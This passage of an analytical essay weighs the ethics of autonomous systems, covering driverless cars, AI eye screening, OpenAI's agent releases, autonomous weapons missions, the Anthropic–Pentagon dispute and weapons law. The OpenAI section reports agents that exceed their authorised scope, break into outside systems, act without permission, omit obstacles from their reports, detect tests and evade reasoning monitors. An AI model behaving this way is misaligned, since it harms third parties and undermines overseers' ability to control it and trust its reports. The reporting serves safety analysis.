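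A better way to distinguish driverless cars from autonomous weapons is to compare how they affect the people exposed to them. A car that works perfectly harms no one and may make pedestrians safer than before, while a weapon that works perfectly kills people. Whether the weapon makes nearby civilians safer depends on what the army would otherwise have done. Taxi companies can also measure how their cars perform over millions of miles on the streets where they work. An army has no comparable record for its next battle, and the enemy will try to make its old records useless.

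Dombrovszki considers this last difference in a footnote. He accepts that camouflage and deception are normal in war, but thinks everyone has an interest in keeping the line between combatants and non-combatants clear. But guerrillas who survive by looking like farmers benefit from blurring it. He also says that autonomous weapons would probably not endanger civilians because they would operate only in militarised zones. This does not address the risk to a civilian such as a lorry driver on a market road.

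These differences don't show that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves. The same standard applies to cars and weapons, and a particular car can fail it while a particular weapon might meet it. A company that tested its cars only in empty car parks and then released them in a city centre would be as reckless as the commander who launched an untested munition over a busy road.

### Eye screening without a doctor

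Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and people may notice nothing until they are losing their sight. LumineticsCore, a system American clinics use to screen for this disease, analyses photographs of the eye and either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No clinician has to interpret the photographs or approve the result. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2018 under its earlier name, IDx-DR, and created a device category for it, "retinal diagnostic software". The rule for that category, section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations, requires clinical evidence of accuracy, training for whoever takes the photographs, and a plan for judging which software changes could affect safety.

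Michael Abràmoff and colleagues published the main trial in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2018. Among 819 patients in primary care clinics, the software detected 87.2 per cent of those with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7 per cent of those without it. At those rates, if a clinic screened 1,000 people and 100 of them had more than mild disease, the software would miss about 13 of the 100 and needlessly refer about 84 of the other 900.

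A needless referral means an extra appointment and some worry for the patient. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly, so another screening a year later may still catch it. That second screening is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the same software may miss the same kind of eye each time. If its errors were independent, it would miss only about 1.6 per cent of people with the disease both times, but in the worst case it would falsely reassure all 13 patients again.

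A careful specialist might miss fewer cases, but many people with diabetes never see one. In a randomised trial of 164 young people, published in *Nature Communications* in 2024, Risa Wolf and colleagues compared AI examinations at the patients' usual diabetes clinic with referral to an eye specialist. Everyone offered the AI examination completed it, while 22 per cent of those referred to a specialist had an examination within six months. If 100 people with the eye disease behaved like these patients, a perfect specialist would find 22 cases, and software as accurate as in the earlier trial would find about 87.

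Screening patients for eye disease is among the easiest uses of uncontrolled AI to defend. The patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, she can refuse, and a doctor can check the result. The defence would fail in a clinic with a specialist on site, unless the software was nearly as accurate as the specialist or freed the specialist to treat people who would otherwise go blind. It would also fail if the clinic told patients with a negative result that their eyes were healthy, and they then ignored blurred vision because they trusted the software.

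### OpenAI's decisions about its agents

Agents can cause many more kinds of damage than eye-screening software, and much of it may fall on people who aren't using them. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which can work as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

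OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. It then gave a small group of testers access to the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and planned to later admit more people who defend computer systems. Other users got a version that refuses far more requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent.

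A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent would be poor protection by itself. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, a criminal would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding within eight tries. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate software to detect abuse and applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts. The company evidently didn't require its safeguards to stop all misuse. It judged that they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which describes a non-strict tolerance level without giving a figure.

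OpenAI allowed the model to be used for some tasks and not others. This restriction can be justified to the owners of computers that criminals might attack, who have no contract with OpenAI and may gain nothing from the model. But it can also harm them. OpenAI acknowledges that its checks can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive work, and if defenders find fewer flaws, attackers may find them first. Whether the owners are safer overall depends on how many attackers have other tools that are just as good, which nobody seems to have measured.

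Another weak point is OpenAI's monitoring of the model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a task, to stop unauthorised actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. But it also says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. An agent that breaks fewer rules but is harder to catch may still be an improvement, though how much of one depends on whether the tests find most of the rule-breaking.

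At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, the model gave up less often when a task became hard, but it did not meet the company's standard for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it could continue without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it work through obstacles.

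Users and outsiders have different interests in that balance. Suppose, with invented figures, that an older agent finishes 80 of every 100 jobs and interferes with a stranger's system once in 10,000 jobs. A newer agent finishes 90 of every 100 but interferes once in 1,000. A user might happily switch, because she gets ten more jobs done out of every 100 and someone else suffers most of the damage. The stranger's risk rises tenfold with no benefit to him. He could reasonably reject the new agent, especially as the user already has one that works fairly well.

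OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra therefore fits the test of fair risk better than it fits the idea that using an uncontrollable system is wrong in itself. OpenAI kept building such agents, and its customers could still use GPT-6 Astra. It compared the new model with a standard and judged that the model fell short. Because a safer alternative was already on sale, the company could protect outsiders with little loss to its users, though with some loss to itself.

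OpenAI's agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face during a test and reached government websites without permission. The owners of those systems bore the risk of experiments whose benefits went mainly to OpenAI and its future customers. Cancelling a release doesn't address this risk, because it arises before release. Limiting what an agent can reach is a more relevant precaution, since engineers can do this even when they can't foresee what the agent will do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

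On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with tighter cybersecurity limits than before, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). In an internal test with recent flaws in Google's Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Yet OpenAI says the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work, because they refuse more of the riskier requests. The company gave up some known benefits to reduce a risk to strangers, as it had with GPT-6 Astra.

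It is less clear that the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra have gone away. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting takes away some of a user's ability to correct an agent, even if the agent never leaves its authorised scope. Suppose a user tells an agent to copy a database and then delete the original. If the agent reports that it has finished but doesn't mention that three files would not copy, she loses them without a chance to intervene. OpenAI might still reasonably consider this less dangerous than agents exceeding their authority.

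The test results may also make the new Astra look better behaved than it is. It showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. thezvi infers that equal scores on such tests mean OpenAI is losing ground. The evidence does not establish this, since a model can recognise a test and still behave the same way outside it. Still, OpenAI now has less reason to assume that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use.

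OpenAI sets the standard, runs many of the tests and earns money from the release, so its position is much like that of a defence ministry that licenses its own weapons. Its willingness to cancel a launch while competing with Anthropic is some evidence that it takes the standard seriously. But the people most exposed to its agents still have little say. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the company may ask the user to review the action before the agent continues. She is the right person to ask about a threat to her own files, but OpenAI may also ask her about a threat to a stranger's server, even though she wants the job finished.

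## Which military missions could pass the moral tests

Navies have used autonomous weapons for decades to shoot down missiles, and few people object, but many more would object to sending a machine into a town to decide whom to kill. Whether a mission is permissible depends on who is nearby, what harm a mistake would cause, what other ways the military has to achieve its aim, and whether anyone could call off the attack.

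### Intercepting missiles

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun for shooting at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. Wood, in *The Problem with Killer Robots*, counts it as fully autonomous, because it can detect and fire at missiles or fast aircraft without any human input. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites it as proof that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of behaviour. (She published her proposal for advance control directives under the name Devitt.)

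An automatic gun can defend a crew against missiles, which have nobody on board to respect or spare. It can fail by letting a missile through or by shooting down a friendly or civilian aircraft. Without it, many of the crew might die, because they can't aim by hand in the few seconds they have. They can switch the gun off when friendly aircraft are close, but they can seldom stop a burst in time once it has begun.

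Reichberg (2024), in *Risks of Weaponry Integrated with Artificial Intelligence*, defends Aegis, the system that American warships use against aircraft and missiles, on similar grounds. He thinks its benefits outweigh its known risks because it has been tested for years and relies mainly on an older kind of AI that engineers understand well. He is much more worried about neural networks that recognise targets. But understanding the software doesn't prevent every accident. The USS Vincennes, which shot down the Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board, was an Aegis ship. The system correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending.

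During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The British inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad, and the plane's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. They could have held fire, but their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

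The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot batteries shot down a friendly aircraft roughly once every 20,000 sorties. The Board noted that with so many flights and some 60 batteries, even a very unlikely error could be expected to kill someone. It also judged that Patriot had destroyed eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged, and probably the ninth. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes eleven engagements, of which about 18 per cent were against friendly aircraft. A pilot would care more about the risk per sortie, while an officer deciding whether to trust a single alarm would care more about the share of engagements that were against friendly aircraft.

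Missile interception can pass all the moral tests if commanders keep crewed aircraft away from the weapon or have another dependable way to tell those aircraft from missiles.

### Combat in the air and under water

An autonomous aircraft or submarine may operate where few civilians are present, but an airliner can stray into a combat zone, and fishing boats and neutral submarines use the same seas. The alternatives to autonomy are human crews and remote control. Radio waves don't travel far through sea water, so it may be impossible to call off a submarine's attack.

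If the target has no crew, this mission is much like intercepting a missile, and Wallach makes an exception for weapons that attack only unmanned submarines. If it has a crew, Sparrow's objection about respect and Leveringhaus's about mercy both apply. Someone who cares only about fair risk could still approve the mission if trials included airliners and neutral ships, or if the navy kept both out of the area.

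One mistaken attack on a neutral submarine could also start a war. Reichberg quotes the security analyst Nathan Leys, who suggests that autonomy could make such a mistake less likely to lead to war. If a machine attacks an ally's forces by mistake, leaders who want peace can call it an accident, since "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." Here the responsibility gap would save lives. But a government could use the same excuse for a deliberate attack, and after it had done so once or twice, nobody would believe it when it reported a genuine accident.

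### Armoured vehicles in a border zone

Suppose a country facing invasion evacuates a strip of land along its border and launches munitions that spend twenty minutes attacking any armoured vehicles there. The people they might hit by mistake are farmers who have come back for their animals, ambulance crews, and the country's own retreating troops. If the munitions have a data link, an operator can call off an attack until the enemy jams the link.

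The country could lay anti-tank mines instead. A mine can't tell a tank from a heavy tractor and may still be in the ground ten years later, so the munitions could easily be safer for civilians. The user also aims the munitions by choosing the zone and the type of target, and the officer who declared the zone empty can be held responsible if it wasn't. Sparrow could still object on behalf of the tank crews, but then he would have to object to the mines as well.

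The closest real evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Typically an operator picks the target, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the link. The Pentagon would call such a drone semi-autonomous. The figures measure how often the drones hit the targets operators chose, but not how often the operators chose wrongly or the software switched to something else.

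Conroy says that fighters have also adapted AI-enabled commercial drones in Syria, Yemen, Sudan and Myanmar. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) describes a growing role for AI in targeting in Ukraine and Gaza. Neither source gives error rates. The American military said that humans made the final decisions in the 2026 conflict with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Public evidence about weapons that choose their own targets in battle is therefore still limited, and it doesn't show whether they are safer or more dangerous than soldiers.

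### A trench that holds only soldiers

Wood's example of a purely military trench removes the danger to civilians, but a trench can still contain medics, soldiers trying to surrender, and wounded men who can no longer fight. Nobody may attack these people, so a machine that shoots everyone makes a mistake each time it kills one of them. Infantry make such mistakes too, especially if they throw in grenades before they look, and many of the attackers may die. A machine that usually recognised surrender could be safer for everyone than an infantry assault.

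In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had taken Russian soldiers prisoner using only drones and ground robots. People controlled these machines remotely, which kept the attackers out of danger and let them see and accept the surrender. Jamming doesn't always prevent remote control, because both armies in Ukraine fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using radio. When such a link is available, an army that must use the safest force for the mission has little reason to let the machine decide.

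If no link is possible, the arguments lead to different conclusions. A defender of fair risk could approve a machine that had passed realistic trials involving surrendering and wounded soldiers. Leveringhaus and Sparrow would object to it more strongly than to attacks on tanks, because it hunts individual men at close range and nobody can decide to spare one.

### People in a town

In a town, fighters may look like everyone else. *What Role Should AI Play in War?* (Silk, 2024) mentions an AI system that Israel used to determine targets even though it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The figure comes from an April 2024 report by the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Unnamed intelligence officers described Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Officers had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about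 nine in ten correct. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said it had only a database for cross-checking intelligence.

Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the attacks, though some of them said they spent about twenty seconds on each name. It reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people. A 10 per cent error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on the list. That rate also excludes relatives and neighbours killed in strikes on correctly identified fighters.

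Silk asks whether a 10 per cent error rate would be decisive if people were wrong in 15 or 20 per cent of cases. The software's lower error rate would count strongly in its favour if software and people judged the same cases and the army attacked equally often with either. But a program that names many more people can still produce more mistakes in total, just as a safer weapon can if commanders use it more often.

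Human approval is a weak safeguard when officers are in a hurry, and Reichberg wants arms control talks to cover systems that only give advice. Conroy adds that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harms to civilians in recent conflicts, using AI that did exactly what they asked, and better software would not have prevented those harms.

An army that wants to attack fighters in a town can usually send soldiers, wait, or try to arrest them. Anyone who proposes autonomous weapons instead has to show that the weapons would put civilians at less risk. No public evidence comes close to showing this, and the example in which machines killed two civilians instead of twenty was hypothetical.

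### Launching nuclear weapons

A nuclear missile launched by mistake could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall it. If people rather than an AI system decide whether to launch, they may also be wrong, but they can doubt their instruments. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

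Suppose each of the nine countries with nuclear weapons had an automatic launch system with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of firing by mistake. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one mistaken launch would be about 4.4 per cent. Testing could not show that the rate was even that low, since nobody can stage thousands of realistic nuclear crises. Reichberg hopes states will agree to keep computers from making command decisions about nuclear weapons, because the consequences of an error would be unacceptable.

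### Where the arguments agree

| Mission | Can the user aim? | Respect and mercy | Can someone answer for errors? | Is the risk fair? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intercepting missiles | Yes | No objection | Yes | Yes, if aircraft stay clear |
| Air and underwater combat | Yes, where traffic is sparse | Objection if the target has a crew | Usually, but accidents are easy to fake | Yes, if trials cover neutral craft |
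| Armour in a border zone | Yes, if the zone is empty of civilians | Objection, as with mines | Yes, the officer who declared it empty | Yes, if safer than mines or shells |
| Trench with only soldiers | Yes | Strong objection | Doubtful if it kills men who surrender | Only if remote control is impossible and trials go well |
| People in a town | Not at high error rates | Strong objection | Doubtful | Not on present evidence |
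| Nuclear launch | No, the effects spread too far | Strong objection | Nobody could make up for it | No, one failure is too many |

The arguments all allow missile interceptors and rule out automatic nuclear launches, but for different reasons. Sparrow can accept an interceptor because it doesn't target a person, and Simpson and Müller can accept it because it reduces the risk to everyone nearby. A government can therefore adopt both policies without deciding which theory is right. The theories differ most on the trench mission, where there are no civilians but every target is a person.

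### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, use its language model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the department had always prohibited both this use and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

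Anthropic's chief executive gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

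The department argued mainly about who should decide. At a meeting on 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary, accused Amodei of wanting personal control of the military.

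Anthropic worried that Claude would attack the wrong people, while the department worried that Claude or its maker would hold back when needed. A commander has reason to fear both. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier who can withhold, alter or set conditions on a technology creates a risk in battle even if it intends no sabotage. That risk is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it is not evidence that Claude can choose targets reliably.

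On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then formally designated the company a "supply-chain risk" under two laws. Anthropic's refusal prompted one of these decisions, according to an appeals court order reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

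Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair process. She cancelled the designation under one law and made her earlier injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Lin also found that the limits on military use were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

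The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the law concerns products that someone may "manipulate" so that they stop working as the government needs. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, even if Anthropic has "noble intentions". Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

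On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had still not decided, and Morse thought it would probably agree to the request (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither ruling settles whether Claude, or any other model, could run a weapon safely.

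Amodei objects to fully autonomous weapons only for now, whereas Sparrow's and Leveringhaus's objections would remain however accurate the weapons became. Amodei does say that "without proper oversight" the weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment of professional troops, but that condition leaves open that this too could change. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is closer to a permanent one, since he calls it incompatible with democratic values.

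Anyone who says "not yet" should be able to say what would change their mind. Amodei's statement gives no acceptable failure rate and doesn't distinguish a cleared border zone from a town. Without such a standard, the company could keep refusing after the evidence had improved, or give in to commercial pressure before it had. His claim also doesn't count against the guns on warships, which don't need a language model.

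### Whether easy missions stay easy

An enemy can turn an easy mission into a hard one by changing how its vehicles look. In 2024 Russian troops in Ukraine began covering tanks with large metal sheds to protect them from drones. Suppose the munitions in the border zone stop recognising these tanks and so don't attack them. That failure alone endangers no civilians. But if engineers respond by retraining the software to attack anything that looks like a moving shed, it may attack a farmer's trailer.

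The engineers should then repeat the trials, but a defence executive whom Reichberg cites says that full testing of an advanced military system can take eight years or more. He also warns that fear of losing an arms race may lead states to skip tests. One answer is to let approval lapse whenever the enemy changes tactics or the engineers change the software. Another is to rely on limits that don't require the weapon to recognise anything, such as an empty zone and a small fuel tank. These limits can still fail if the enemy moves civilians into the zone, so someone must keep watching it.

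Armed forces may also move a weapon to harder missions themselves. The US Navy developed Phalanx, a short-range gun, to stop missiles at sea. A later version could also fire at small boats, which have people in them, and it had a camera to help sailors identify targets. In 2005 the US Army began using another version on land in Iraq to destroy incoming rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds blew up in the air so that fewer would fall on people below. Without these changes, the gun's record against missiles at sea would have been poor evidence for either new use.

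This is a reason to approve a weapon for one mission at a time, and to refuse it to an army that won't accept such limits, though it doesn't make it wrong to defend a ship against missiles. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". A supplier that agreed on those terms to help defend a border zone would have no contractual way to object if the department later used the same software in a town.

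### Whether precise machines need to kill

Wood uses the case for autonomous weapons to argue against lethal ones. If robots have the advantages over soldiers that Arkin expects, and better aim as well, they should usually be able to stop enemy soldiers without killing them. An army wins by putting enough enemy soldiers out of action, and a bullet through the knee normally does that. If killing them would gain nothing more, it is wrong to design a robot to do it.

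Wood also relies on international law. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering" and requires states to review new weapons before using them. A 1997 ICRC report proposed counting a weapon as causing such suffering if more than 25 per cent of the people it hit died in the field, or more than 5 per cent in hospital. Robots that always aimed at the head or heart would probably exceed the first limit. Wood infers that a state must first show that lethal robots have a real military advantage over non-lethal ones.

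If defenders of lethal robots answer this argument by saying that robots aren't precise enough to wound reliably, they weaken their claim that robots would fight more humanely. But recognising the right person and hitting a particular part of his body are different skills. A robot might tell soldiers from farmers very well and still be unable to hit a running man's knee at 300 metres. A man shot in the leg may also die within minutes, or he may go on shooting.

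Some lawyers hold that soldiers may attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, without showing that each death is necessary. Wood answers that the rule against unnecessary suffering concerns the design of weapons, and that even in battle, violence must serve a military purpose. His answer is plausible for a robot with a rifle. It matters little for missile interceptors, which don't aim at people, and is harder to apply to a submarine, since sinking one usually kills the crew. A munition might be able to hit a tank's tracks instead of its turret, but the crew could still fire the gun.

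When a mission requires killing, Wood suggests that the robot ask a human for permission. In a fast air battle, a person could give blanket permission when the enemy first appears, and the aircraft would then fight at its own speed. This makes someone responsible for starting the fight. But a commander who launches a loitering munition has also given permission in advance, so the only difference may be a few minutes. Blanket permission also doesn't let anyone spare a particular pilot.

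The argument is strongest for fighting in trenches and towns, where robots would face people at close range. It holds even if robots aren't very good at recognising their targets. If a robot mistakes a farmer for a fighter and shoots him in the leg, he will probably live, and the army can apologise and pay for his treatment. However, commanders might send robots out more often if they believed hardly anyone would die, and enough extra missions could cancel the benefit.

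## Laws and treaty proposals on unpredictable autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a government that wants to launch autonomous munitions into a border zone has to apply rules written for guns, bombs and rockets. The most important of these rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that Wood cites on unnecessary suffering.

### Weapons that nobody can aim or contain

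Article 51(4) of the Protocol forbids indiscriminate attacks and describes three kinds. In the first, the attackers don't direct the attack at a specific military objective, as when a soldier fires an ordinary rifle into a crowd. In the second, they use a weapon that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", such as armed balloons that drift with the wind. In the third, they use a weapon, such as smallpox, whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

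The ban on the second and third kinds resembles the argument that using uncontrollable weapons is wrong in itself, since the attack is unlawful even if by luck it kills only soldiers. But someone has to decide what "cannot" means. In May 1995 Croatian Serb forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb and killed seven people. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted their leader, Milan Martić, in 2007. The judges found the unguided rocket "incapable of hitting specific targets" because of its characteristics and because the crews had fired it at the limit of its range. They didn't say how large an error would have been acceptable. Under their reasoning, the same rocket might be lawful at a shorter distance or against a large military base in open country.

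The duties to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and to take feasible precautions also apply to weapons that a commander can aim, and they don't set a numerical limit either.

### What a reviewer has to decide

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not joined the Protocol, but its own policy requires similar legal reviews.

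Suppose a government lawyer has to review the loitering munition. The engineers show her 299 trials in which it attacked no civilian lorries, so she can be 95 per cent confident that it attacks fewer than 1 in 100. No law specifies what rate is low enough, how confident she must be, or how many of the trials should have taken place at dusk.

The reviewer also has to decide what use to expect. She could approve the munition for an empty desert and refuse it for a market road, and the phrase "in some or all circumstances" fits a split decision like this. But her approval protects lorry drivers only if commanders obey its conditions. If engineers retrain the software six months later, she has to decide whether it is now a new weapon, a problem that rarely arises with a rifle.

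States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues mention Article 36 as a possible way to enforce future rules, but doubt that it is suitable now because it has so little content.

### Failure rates in earlier rules

A 1996 protocol on landmines already sets maximum failure rates for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. At most one mine in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

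The United States tried something similar with cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells or rockets that release many small bomblets. Some bomblets don't explode on landing and may kill civilians years later. In 2008 Robert Gates, then the defence secretary, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. One American launcher could fire twelve rockets with 644 bomblets each, so even a 1 per cent failure rate would leave about 77 of the 7,728 bomblets unexploded on the ground.

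It is also hard to know whether a weapon meets such a standard. The Israeli M85 bomblet, which had a self-destruct mechanism, failed around 1 per cent of the time in tests. After Israel used M85s in southern Lebanon in 2006, Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern estimated in a 2007 report for Norwegian People's Aid that about 10 per cent had failed, although the bomblet is a simple machine and nobody was trying to make it fail. A neural network that recognises vehicles could easily do much worse in battle than in trials, because it is more complex and an enemy may try to fool it.

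The Pentagon never applied the 1 per cent rule in full, and it could easily abandon the rule because the United States had set it only for itself. In 2017, with the deadline a year away and too few replacements available, the Pentagon issued a new policy that let commanders keep using the old stocks. New purchases had to meet the 1 per cent standard or have other safety features, such as bomblets that deactivate themselves. In 2023 the United States gave Ukraine cluster shells that it said had a failure rate of no more than 2.35 per cent.

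The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than 100 states have joined, bans cluster munitions without setting an acceptable failure rate. It exempts munitions with fewer than ten submunitions if each submunition weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic mechanisms to both destroy and deactivate itself.

An inspector can check these features in a workshop, whereas checking a failure rate takes thousands of firings. Rules for autonomous weapons could use the same method. An inspector can measure a munition's fuel capacity and confirm that the weapon will come down after twenty minutes, even if she does not know how its software recognises a tank.

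The requirement to detect a target is odd here because it favours weapons that find their own targets. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which the convention exempts, releases two submunitions that search the ground below for armoured vehicles and fire at what they find. This arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition. The negotiators in 2008 treated a weapon's ability to find its own target as a protection for civilians, and it probably is one compared with scattering hundreds of bomblets over a field.

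The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines is stricter. It bans any mine designed to explode because of the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", and makes no exception for mines that reliably destroy themselves. Even perfect reliability would not answer the objection that a mine cannot tell a soldier from a child. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

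### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The first ban would cover unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC defines as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The second would cover weapons that target people.

Blanchard and colleagues object that no clear line separates predictable weapons from unpredictable ones, because predictability is a matter of degree. They add that a very unpredictable weapon might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm. The word "sufficiently" allows for degrees, but the government lawyer still has to decide how much predictability is enough. The definition does help her by focusing on a weapon's effects, so a munition with poorly understood software might pass if it can fly for only twenty minutes over an empty zone.

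The second ban is much easier to apply. It would forbid autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, in wording that the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) takes largely from the landmine treaty. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects police forces, criminals and terrorists would get hold of them.

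These reasons are mostly predictions, so evidence could overturn them. If a machine recognised surrender better than infantry do, the first reason would be much weaker, though the danger of misuse by criminals would remain. The ban would also allow weapons that target tanks to attack tanks with people inside. Sparrow could ask why a tank's crew deserve less respect than a person on foot.

The ICRC wants states to use the remaining weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Its example is a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A weapon sent to destroy the bus could arrive after it has returned to civilian use, whereas a tank seldom stops being a military target. This rule would not have saved the lorry driver, because the munition was already meant to attack only armoured vehicles.

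The US directive of 2023, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update, bans neither kind of weapon. It normally requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development and again before forces receive it. These officials could approve a weapon that hunts soldiers in a trench. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles are exempt from this review. The deputy secretary can also waive it, but not the legal review, when the military need is urgent.

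### What the experts agreed in September 2026

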